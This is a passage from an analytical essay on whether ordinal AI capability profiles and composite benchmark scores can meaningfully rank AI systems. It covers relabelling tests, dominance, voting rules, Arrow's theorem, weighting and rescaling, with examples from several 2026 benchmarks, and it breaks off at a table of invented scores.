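Measurement theorists consider a statement about scores meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted relabelling of the scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length as an example: inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion shouldn't depend on which one is used. "This table is twice as long as that one" passes this test. On an ordinal scale, "this agent has a higher level of autonomy than that one" also passes. "The step from level 3 to level 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2" fails, because a permitted relabelling can stretch either step.

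### Relabelling the four profiles

The table below adds up the levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems. The last column shows the totals after relabelling generality levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 5, which keeps them in order:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total | Total after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
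| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

Waymo leads Claude 14 to 13 with the original labels, but Claude leads 15 to 14 with the new ones, so the claim "Waymo has a higher total than Claude" fails the test.

Ranking systems by their totals still depends on the choice of labels, even if all four axes share one set. If levels 1 to 4 become 1, 2, 5 and 6 on every axis, Claude leads Waymo by 21 to 20. Medians have the same problem. Stevens permits them on ordinal scales, but he had in mind numbers from a single scale, and a 3 for autonomy and a 3 for efficacy come from different scales. Waymo's median is 4 and Claude's is 3, but if autonomy levels 3 and 4 become 7 and 8, and generality level 3 becomes 9, Waymo's median stays at 4 and Claude's rises to 5.5.

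### Why adding levels often works anyway

Stevens noted that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal. He did not want to ban averaging ordinal scores, because it often "leads to fruitful results", but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the use of scale types to decide which statistics to allow. They retell a story from 1953 about a professor who sells numbers for football shirts and is accused of giving first-year students low ones. The numbers only identify players, yet comparing averages is a sensible way to test the accusation. Whether a calculation makes sense depends on the question. In the same way, adding up levels is a good check on whether one assessor gives higher numbers than another, because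 that question is about the numbers. This reasoning doesn't justify using the totals to decide which system is more advanced, because that question is about the systems themselves.

There are also statistical reasons why the forbidden averages often work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that common methods such as regression tolerate moderately stretching a scale. With large samples, people also tend to draw conclusions only about order. If thousands of people rate two products from 1 to 5 and the averages are 3.3 and 3.7, it is usually safe to say they prefer the second, even though a gap of 0.4 has no clear meaning.

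This defence works best when there are many scores, so that unequal steps partly cancel out, and when no step is vastly larger than the rest. A profile has only four levels, so little can cancel out. The defence also needs evidence about the sizes of the steps, and the written descriptions provide almost none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to providing it with empowerment, a possible measure of impact that runs from 0 to 1. Their constrained, intermediate and comprehensive levels would each cover about a third of that range. Even so, equal steps in empowerment might not be equal steps in danger or usefulness.

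Without such evidence, an assessor can at least work out how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse each result. The last column below supposes that one step has an unusual size and all the others are equal:

| Higher total | Lower total | When the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 13 | AlphaGo, 7 | Never |
| Claude, 13 | ChatGPT-3.5, 10 | Never |
| Waymo, 14 | AlphaGo, 7 | Never |
| Waymo, 14 | ChatGPT-3.5, 10 | Generality step from 2 to 3 is worth more than five other steps |
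| ChatGPT-3.5, 10 | AlphaGo, 7 | Autonomy step from 2 to 3 is worth more than four other steps |
| Waymo, 14 | Claude, 13 | Generality step from 2 to 3 is worth more than two other steps |

Someone could reasonably think that moving from one family of tasks to several domains matters more than twice as much as the autonomy step from 3 to 4. That would put Claude ahead of Waymo, so Waymo's lead over Claude means almost nothing. Waymo's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 is more reliable, because reversing it would require weighting the steps much more unequally.

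### Dominance and partial orders

In each of the three pairs that never reverse, one system dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Renumbering the levels without changing their order preserves these relations, so the dominant system always has the higher total. If each system is higher than the other on some axis, widening the gap between two adjacent levels far enough can put either system first. Comparing totals of ordered levels is therefore meaningful only when one system dominates the other.

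Dominance produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Claude is above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo is above AlphaGo, but the other three pairs are unranked. Of the 24 ways to rank four systems, only five are consistent with these three results, and relabelling can produce any of them. Claude comes first in three of the five and Waymo in two, while AlphaGo is never higher than third.

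An unranked pair is not a tie. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are unranked relative to each other, and so are ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo. If both pairs were ties, AlphaGo would also tie with Waymo, but Waymo dominates AlphaGo.

The share of ranked pairs tends to fall as the number of axes grows. If each of two systems scores higher than the other on some axis, the pair has no order, and adding axes cannot give it one. A new axis can also remove the order from a pair that had one. The share can rise only when a new axis separates two systems that tied on every earlier axis. With autonomy alone, five of the six pairs have an order, and AlphaGo and Claude tie. Adding efficacy separates those two but leaves AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 without an order, so the count stays at five. Adding goal complexity changes none of the orderings, and adding generality reduces the count to three.

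If the axes were unrelated and no two systems ever tied, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other on $k$ axes would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = \frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}}$$

That is one in two for two axes, one in eight for four, and one in 128 for the eight axes of INSYTE. Real axes are often related, so the true share is usually higher. But rankings often differ even within a single test. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

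Scoring errors can still change a ranking based on dominance. Neither Waymo nor Claude dominates the other, but Waymo would dominate Claude if an assessor mistakenly rated Waymo's generality at 3 instead of 2.

### The area of a radar chart

Ranking profiles by the area of their radar charts has the same problem with four axes as with INSYTE's eight, because the area depends on the order of the spokes. Four spokes stand at right angles, so the area is

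$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_3)(r_2 + r_4)$$

where $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the levels in order around the chart. With AlphaGo's axes in the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, the area is ½ × 5 × 2, or 5. Swapping efficacy and goal complexity gives ½ × 4 × 3, or 6.

Rearranging the spokes doesn't change the order of these four systems. ChatGPT-3.5 has an area of 12 or 12.5, and Claude and Waymo have 21 and 24 in every arrangement. Rearranging the spokes can change the order of other systems. A system with levels 5, 5, 1 and 1 has an area of 18 when its high levels are next to each other and 10 when they are opposite. A system with levels 3, 3, 3 and 2 always has an area of 15, so which of the two has the larger area depends on how the designer orders the spokes.

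Area also exaggerates differences, because it multiplies levels together. Waymo's total is twice AlphaGo's, but its shape is at least four times as large.

### Ranking by votes

Voting rules can combine rankings from several axes even when the distances between levels are unknown. Each axis serves as a voter that ranks the systems, and the rule turns these rankings into a result. Because such rules use only the order, relabelling the levels without changing their order can't change the result.

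*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) sets out several rules of this kind for AI benchmarks. Under the Borda count, a system earns one point for every system below it in each ranking. With half a point for each tie, Waymo gets 9.5 points, Claude 8.5, ChatGPT-3.5 4.5 and AlphaGo 1.5. The Condorcet method compares systems in pairs, and a system wins if it ranks higher than each of the others on more axes than it ranks lower. Waymo is the Condorcet winner, beating Claude by two axes to one with a tie on goal complexity.

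Waymo's win still depends on the list of axes. If the designers had split generality into range of topics and range of skills, and Claude led on both, the two systems would tie 2–2.

The Borda count can also change the order of systems already in the table when others are added. Suppose three more chatbots are added with the same profile as ChatGPT-3.5. Waymo beats each of them on three axes, gaining 3 points per chatbot. Claude beats each of them on three axes and ties on the fourth, gaining 3.5 points per chatbot. Claude now leads Waymo by 19 to 18.5, although neither system has changed.

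Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others on real benchmarks. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 language models on a world history test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. *Beyond Arrow* reports such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

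Some ranking rules are less sensitive than others to which systems are included. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, an older language benchmark with 30 entries, and added the others one at a time. Under the Borda count, the order of the original two changed about 8 times on average as the others were added. Under the Copeland rule, which counts a system's pairwise wins minus its losses, it changed about 3 times on average. Averaging the scores never changed their order, because a system's average doesn't depend on which other systems are included.

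The choice of rule can also determine which system ranks first. On GLUE, all five voting rules that Rofin and colleagues compared put the same system first as plain averaging did. On its successor, SuperGLUE, three of the five put a different system first.

Pairwise majorities can fail more dramatically, by going round in a circle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found these rankings:

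| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model comes first. A search through combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

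### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all of these problems. Suppose there are at least three systems and at least two axes. No rule that works only from the ranking on each axis can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
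- Weak Pareto: if system A is above system B on every axis, A is above B in the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on their order on each axis, and never on a third system.
- Non-dictatorship: no single axis always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the independence condition, and majority voting breaks the social ordering condition. Ranking the systems by autonomy alone satisfies everything except non-dictatorship. Dominance satisfies everything except social ordering, because it leaves some pairs unranked. The theorem doesn't apply to adding up levels, because addition uses the distances between levels as well as their order, but an ordinal scale doesn't define those distances. Anyone who wants a complete ranking from ordered levels has to accept one of these failures.

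*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) tries to measure how serious the failures are in practice. It measures a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of models differs between tasks, and its sensitivity by how far the final ranking could move after a change that should not matter.

For benchmarks that combine rankings, the irrelevant change was adding models. For benchmarks that average scores, it was altering a task without changing the order of the models on it, for example by giving some questions random answer keys. Random keys pull the models' scores on that task closer together, which has the same effect as relabelling levels with smaller steps.

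Among seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable. A benchmark that repeats one task is perfectly stable but has no diversity, and one with random rankings is diverse but unstable. None of the 18 had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that would move the ranking most, so their results are better evidence of how far a ranking can move than of how far it usually does. Still, the trade-off is a problem for composite scores built from axes such as autonomy and generality. People choose these axes because they describe different things, so the axes are likely to rank systems differently.

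### When a consistent order exists

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible combination of rankings, including ones that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues drop this requirement and look for combinations on which majority voting works. The best known are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each metric, one model is best and the others get worse with distance from it in either direction. For instance, if the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might peak at the small end and accuracy nearer the large end.

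In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting never produces a cycle when the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. In that case, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

On MMLU's questions about human ageing, all three rankings are single-peaked if an early 2023 version of GPT-4 is in the middle of the line. That version comes second on accuracy and speed and first on length, while a later version and GPT-3.5 each come last on at least one metric. The early version also beats each rival on two of the three metrics. The formal logic rankings can't be single-peaked, because each model comes last on one metric, so whichever model went in the middle would be worse on that metric than the models on both sides of it.

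Gordienko and colleagues tested how common this structure is with results from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several metrics for each model. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, making 3,486 settings, and checked all 57 MMLU subjects in each. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 settings, or 40.9%. The mix of metrics made a large difference. With three metrics, the shares of individual cases were:

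| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Single-peaked rankings guarantee a consistent order, but other combinations can also produce one, which is why the second column is higher.

The agreement in the top row is unsurprising, because the accuracy metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. A profile of autonomy, efficacy and generality is probably more like the bottom row, where almost one case in five had no consistent majority ranking. Most of the model sets were also small, including 60 random groups of three to five, and the structure became rarer as the sets grew.

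Only four of 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection met any of the conditions that Gordienko and colleagues proved sufficient for a consistent majority ranking, though 40 had such a ranking anyway. On another 21, one model beat all the rest even though the full ranking contained a cycle or some other inconsistency.

They recommend reporting only as much order as the comparisons support. If the majority ranking is consistent, they suggest publishing it. If it isn't, they suggest naming the model that beats every other model. When no model does, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choosing from it by whatever matters most for the job. The shortlist was smaller than the full set of models on 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets.

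### Whether measured scores solve the problem

Unlike a level, a pass rate or a time horizon is on a ratio scale, but Lewis argues that this is true only while the number describes performance on the test. A student who scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better.

Lewis concludes that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. His argument depends on how closely a score tracks what the test measures, and how closely that tracks what people care about. Scores can still rank systems when both relationships are loose, as long as higher scores tend to go with more of what people care about, but equal differences in score represent equal improvements only if both relationships are almost exact.

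Time horizons show how the apparent size of an advance depends on the scale used to measure it. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, the 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings instead makes the same step about 1.3 units, which sounds more reasonable. But Lewis finds that the number of doublings rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, at about one doubling for every six percentage points, so nearly the same data can be plotted as an explosive curve or a steady line.

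A more elaborate scale does not necessarily measure the distances between levels either. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks, has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Rank order is a bad measure of progress because a company could release a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, and the best model would then appear to have climbed a hundred places instead of one.

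The best reply is that scientists already use scales that aren't uniquely correct. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that even temperature in kelvin isn't obviously the right scale for every purpose. When cooling a quantum computer, removing one degree near absolute zero is far harder than removing one degree at room temperature. Engineers still use kelvin because they can build models that predict outcomes from it and keep checking those models. On this view, a capability scale is justified by what it predicts, whether or not its steps match some true amount of capability.

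Lewis accepts part of this. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, and physicists arrived at a better scale by improving theory and instruments together. He doubts that AI measurement will improve this way soon, because AI measures disagree much more than thermometers did and there are few fixed points like freezing and boiling to check them against.

The reply is convincing for narrow questions. A manager who wants to know whether an agent can finish four-hour tasks needs only a measure in hours, not a general scale of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a related essay, makes a similar exception for metrics that directly estimate real-world quantities. For general progress, it suggests tracking milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side. The reply is weaker for an overall score, because people using the score would first have to agree on what it should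 predict.

Lewis's argument has little effect on rankings by a single measure, since he accepts that higher scores usually indicate more ability, but it does affect rankings that combine measures. Suppose one agent has a time horizon of one hour in software and nine in science, and another has four hours in both. The first has the higher average, at five hours to four. If the assessor averages doublings instead, the first agent's typical horizon is three hours and the second agent ranks higher. Both calculations use the same measurements, so the assessor can choose between them only by considering the work a buyer has in mind. If that work is mostly three-hour software tasks, the second agent is the better choice regardless of the averages.

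## Adding the axes into one score

Turning a profile into a single number involves four choices: which axes to include, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each, and how far a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. These choices would affect which system came first even if Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels were evenly spaced, which their descriptions don't establish.

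Three formulas cover most of the ways to combine the scores. For a system with scores $x_1$ to $x_n$ and weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ that add up to 1, they are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \prod_i x_i^{\,w_i} \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i x_i$$

With equal weights, a point gained on one axis cancels a point lost on another in the arithmetic mean. In the geometric mean, doubling one score cancels halving another, so losing a point lowers the mean more when the score is already low. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so higher scores on other axes can't make up for it.

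| System | Levels | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.50 | 3.36 | 2 |

Waymo leads on both means, but its low generality makes its lead smaller on the geometric mean. Claude leads on the minimum, where Waymo ties with ChatGPT-3.5.

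The formula also affects how much the weights matter. In a weighted sum, Claude overtakes Waymo only when generality counts more than twice as much as each of the other axes. With the geometric mean, it does so once generality counts about 1.42 times as much.

### Putting the axes on a common scale

Scores in different units, such as hours and percentages, need a common scale before anyone can average them sensibly. The usual method is min-max rescaling:

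$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Rescaling sets the lowest value on each axis to 0 and the highest to 1. If those values come from the systems in the table, adding new systems can reverse the order of two that were already there. Rescaling the four systems gives Waymo a mean of 0.875 and Claude 0.79. Suppose we add two systems, one at level 0 on both autonomy and efficacy and the other at level 5 on both, with goal complexity and generality inside the existing ranges. Each step of autonomy or efficacy now counts for less because those ranges are wider, while a step of generality counts as much as before. Claude now leads by 0.80 to 0.775, although neither system has changed. Averaging the original levels avoids this reversal.

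Fixed end points also avoid it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale with ten axes, inspired by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. On each axis, 0 is usually the performance of a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned language model agent, and 1 is a target, such as that of a team of experts. Chojecki would publish these end points and keep them fixed while a leaderboard runs. Anything below the baseline also gets 0, so a system slightly worse than the baseline scores the same as one that is far worse.

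This loss of detail caused a problem in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a benchmark in which agents run a simulated online clothes shop. A profit score of 0 means the shop did no better than one whose operator never acted, and 1 means it did as well as the best of several scripted operators. The small model Qwen3.5-27B almost never made a profit, so nearly all its runs scored 0. When the researchers tried to train it on these scores, it had nothing to learn from, because bad runs and terrible ones got the same score. They solved the problem by extending the scale down to −2.

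The geometric mean is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to the choice of units. Recording a time horizon in minutes instead of hours multiplies every system's score on that axis by 60, which leaves the order of the geometric means unchanged. In an arithmetic mean without rescaling, the same change would make the axis count 60 times as much. But this advantage requires a true zero, which ordered levels don't have, and it disappears if someone subtracts a baseline first.

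### Choosing the weights

Chojecki gives most of his axes a weight of 1. Self-revision (how far a system improves itself without human help) gets 1.5, and embodiment (how well it controls a physical body) gets 0.5. He doesn't derive these numbers. For software-only agents, he drops embodiment and says its 0.5 goes to planning, memory and tool use, but he raises each by 0.25, which adds 0.75 in total. The slip makes little difference to the scores, but it suggests that the weights are rough. His checklist for future users does ask them to compare their weights with equal ones, though.

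*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten domains taken from a leading theory of human cognition, and weights them equally, at 10% each, to prioritise breadth. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The project's website has no scores for later models, so these figures are of little use for judging current systems.

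Equal weights suit a definition based on versatility, because no single domain can dominate. But each ability's share of the total depends on how the theory divides up the mind. The theory treats storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate domains, so long-term memory gets 20% of the total while mathematics gets 10%. A theory that combined the two memory domains and split mathematics into algebra and geometry would reverse those shares, even if nobody had decided that mathematics mattered more.

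Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) also use equal weights in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is meant to help organisations decide how much oversight their own AI agents need. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve axes, including autonomy, data sensitivity and how easily people can undo its actions, then average the scores for the axes that apply. They drew the axes from existing governance frameworks, but they don't argue that all twelve matter equally.

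The weight of an axis can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. StoreBench gives profit a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. Continuity is the share of the simulated working periods that the agent attended. All seven models in the main test attended every period, so continuity added 0.1 to each total and did not affect the order. The models also differed more on profit than on reliability. As a result, profit accounts for about 87% of the gap between the first model and the last, more than its 70% share of the weight.

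### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI systems were good at tasks that draw on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. If a system were perfect in nine of the ten domains but couldn't store any new memories, its total would be 90%, while its geometric mean and its minimum would both be 0. The 90% is misleading because a person who couldn't form lasting memories would struggle in most jobs, but a score of 0 would put the system level with one that could do nothing. Chojecki calls this AGI score "non-compensatory in spirit", but it is a sum with equal weights, so strength in one domain can fully offset weakness in another.

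A weighted average can hide critical failures. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, bankers wrote an average of 150 pass/fail criteria for each of 100 tasks, such as building a financial model or a client presentation. Nice-to-have criteria have a weight of 1 and critical ones have a weight of 10. In a rubric of 150 criteria with an average weight of 5, failing a critical one lowers the score by only 1.3 points out of 100. But the bankers considered work that failed any critical criterion unacceptable to share with a client. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed just over half of the criteria, but only 2% of its work passed every critical one. Lau and colleagues recommend the weighted score for comparing models, and report pass rates to show how useful the work would be.

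Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise uneven systems, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. But his illustrative table gives indices of 0.13 and 0.40 to two invented systems that score zero on at least one axis, when the formula would give both 0. The 0.40 matches the plain average of that system's nine scores. Applied strictly, the formula would give 0 to every agent that can't revise itself, so the index would be useless for comparing them.

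He proposes an additional penalty for systems with uneven levels, which multiplies the geometric mean by the square root of the ratio of the lowest level to the median. Claude's lowest and median levels are both 3, so its score stays at 3.22. Waymo's lowest level is 2 and its median is 4, so its score falls from 3.36 to 2.38, and Claude moves into first place.

In a risk score, where high numbers are bad, the strictest rule takes the highest score instead of the lowest. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any of the twelve axes or operates at autonomy level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk if every score is 1. An intermediate autonomy level can also raise a borderline case from low to medium.

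Under these rules, the average never changes the result, although Liu and colleagues say it helps separate medium risk from low risk. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already makes the agent medium or high risk. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17 and is high risk, while an agent with twelve 2s averages 2 and is only medium risk. In one of their examples, a tool that advises people on decisions averages 1.42 but is high risk because it handles sensitive data.

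They defend the rule on principle, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They acknowledge that this may discourage useful tools, such as the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that identifying such features early lets developers add safeguards, which helps good products last.

The reply doesn't address a separate problem, that adding axes makes a high-risk result more likely. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve unrelated axes, 72% of agents would be high risk. Real axes are often related, so the share would usually be lower, but a new axis can never lower an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents and rate four high risk, three medium and none low. A regulator with limited staff would still have to decide which high-risk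 agents to examine first, and the average might be more useful for that than for setting the tiers.

### When new weights change the order

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested how much a model's place on a leaderboard depends on the weights. It used the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2024. The leaderboard ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao recalculated the ranking with 10,000 sets of random weights, drawn so that every possible combination was equally likely. The model that led under equal weights, which ranked 441st in mathematics, lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials.

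The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average effectively counted one ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, though nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. When they kept only three benchmarks that overlapped little, five of the top ten remained.

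The leaderboard's models are far behind current ones, so these results don't show that today's rankings are equally fragile. In StoreBench, for example, new weights changed very little. Raghuvanshi and colleagues compared their own weights with a set that doubled the weight of reliability to 0.4 and lowered profit to 0.5, and with a ranking by profit alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places, and the only change was that fifth and sixth swapped under the second set. The components explain why:

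| Model | Profit | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first on both profit and reliability and ties with the others on continuity, so it leads under any weights that give profit or reliability some value. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, one model dominates the other, so changing the weights can't reverse their order. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, where GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once reliability counts for more than about half as much as profit.

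Changing the test had a much larger effect. When the models ran the shop for a simulated year with a different scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth to second and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from fifth to last.

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models take part in psychology experiments through a web browser. Finishing the experiment counts for 15% of the score, accuracy for 35%, and showing patterns typical of human behaviour for 50%. They gave completion the lowest weight because it is only a prerequisite, and human-like behaviour the highest because it sets their benchmark apart. The models ranked in the same order under three other sets of weights, including one that counted only human-like behaviour.

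But the order did depend on which sessions Fernandez and colleagues included. Over all sessions, GPT-5.4-nano scored 36.1 and Qwen3-VL scored 26.4. Qwen often stopped before the end of an experiment, and when the researchers left out sessions with too little data to measure human-like behaviour, it led by 48.3 to 45.7. Someone using an agent to finish a job would want to count the abandoned sessions, while a psychologist studying its decisions might not.

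BankerToolBench's ranking also had the models in the same order in each of three runs. This is good evidence that luck didn't determine the order, but it doesn't show whether different weights would change it.

### Correlated and conflicting axes

When two components rank systems similarly, changing their weights makes little difference. When they conflict, no choice of weights can make the composite a good guide to both. Sha and Zhao prove an exact limit for two components. Suppose that both have been rescaled to have the same spread, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. If they have equal weights, the composite's correlation with each one is

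$$\frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Changing the weights raises the correlation with one component and lowers it with the other, so this is the highest correlation a composite can have with both at once. For BBH and MMLU-Pro the limit is 0.99. In a selected group of 188 models, however, scores for mathematics and for reasoning about long stories had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. If autonomy and controllability are as negatively correlated as that, a score that combines them will be a poor guide to either.

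Positive correlations don't guarantee a stable leader, though. Every pair of the six benchmarks was positively correlated across all 4,576 models, yet first place still changed often. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, which keeps the broad order stable but does little to separate the leaders. Sha and Zhao found that the benchmarks agreed less among the strongest models than among those just below them, probably because developers had trained the strongest ones in different ways. When more models are ranked, more of them are also likely to be close enough to the leader to overtake it, so part of the contrast with StoreBench and CogArena may be that they ranked only seven models and four.

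When axes such as autonomy, efficacy and generality are combined into one score, the useful check is whether any of the systems a buyer or regulator is choosing between dominates another. A high average correlation across a long list of systems is weaker evidence, because most of them may not be serious candidates.

### The case for composites in policy

A regulator who has to choose which of 200 systems to inspect first has to rank them. She will weigh the axes against one another even without a written formula, and an official who does this by intuition may treat similar systems differently. A published formula applies the same weights to every system and lets critics see and challenge them. A single number is also easier to follow over time than a dozen separate ones. But people may remember the rank and forget the choices behind it, especially when they use it for a decision that its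 designers never considered.

Governments have long faced the same problem when comparing countries. In 2008 the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*. It advises designers to define what they want to measure before choosing the components, and to check how the components are related. It also recommends that they recalculate the ranking with other reasonable choices and report how far the ranks move. These choices include leaving out a component, filling in missing data differently, or changing the rescaling, the weights or the way of averaging.

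Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, carried out such a check on a ranking of 135 countries. Government policy on AI counts for 60% of a country's score, civil society's involvement for 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%. The weights originated in an exercise for the first edition, in which members of the project's core team each divided 100 points among the components. The team gave civil society a low weight partly because its influence is indirect and partly because of the quality of the data, so the 10% doesn't mean that they think it matters only a sixth as much as policy.

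The study compared rankings from 47 combinations of methods, using a version of the JRC's auditing tool. The methods included seven ways of rescaling, three sets of weights, arithmetic and geometric means, and several methods based only on ranks. With only linear rescaling, about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer, and about two thirds by ten or fewer. The top and bottom of the ranking were the most stable. Norway was first throughout its published range, while China was 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd.

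Geometric averaging changed the ranks most, because many countries had zeros or very uneven scores. The published ranges come only from arithmetic means and leave out each country's highest and lowest ranks. Adeleke and colleagues argue that arithmetic averaging suits a field where many countries are only starting to make policy. That is a reasonable defence of the main ranking, but leaving geometric averaging out of the ranges will make many countries' positions look more certain than they are.

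The index also limits compensation by multiplying a country's score by 0.96 if the government uses one AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and by 0.90 if it uses four or more. A country therefore loses at most a tenth of its score for such systems, and strong policies can still put it above a country that uses none.

The same kind of check would be easy to publish for AI systems. If the axes are weighted equally and combined by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first or second, Waymo first or joint second, ChatGPT-3.5 joint second or third, and AlphaGo always last. A buyer could see from these ranges that the order of the top two depends on the method, but couldn't see that from the averages of 3.50 and 3.25.

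## Whether AI capabilities lie on a single dimension

The main defence of ranking AI systems by one composite score is that if every test puts them in much the same order, the weights hardly affect the ranking and a single number loses very little information. Researchers can test this defence by examining whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, and why.

### Finding a general factor

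One way to check is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the variation that remains. The scores below are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Mathematics minus coding |
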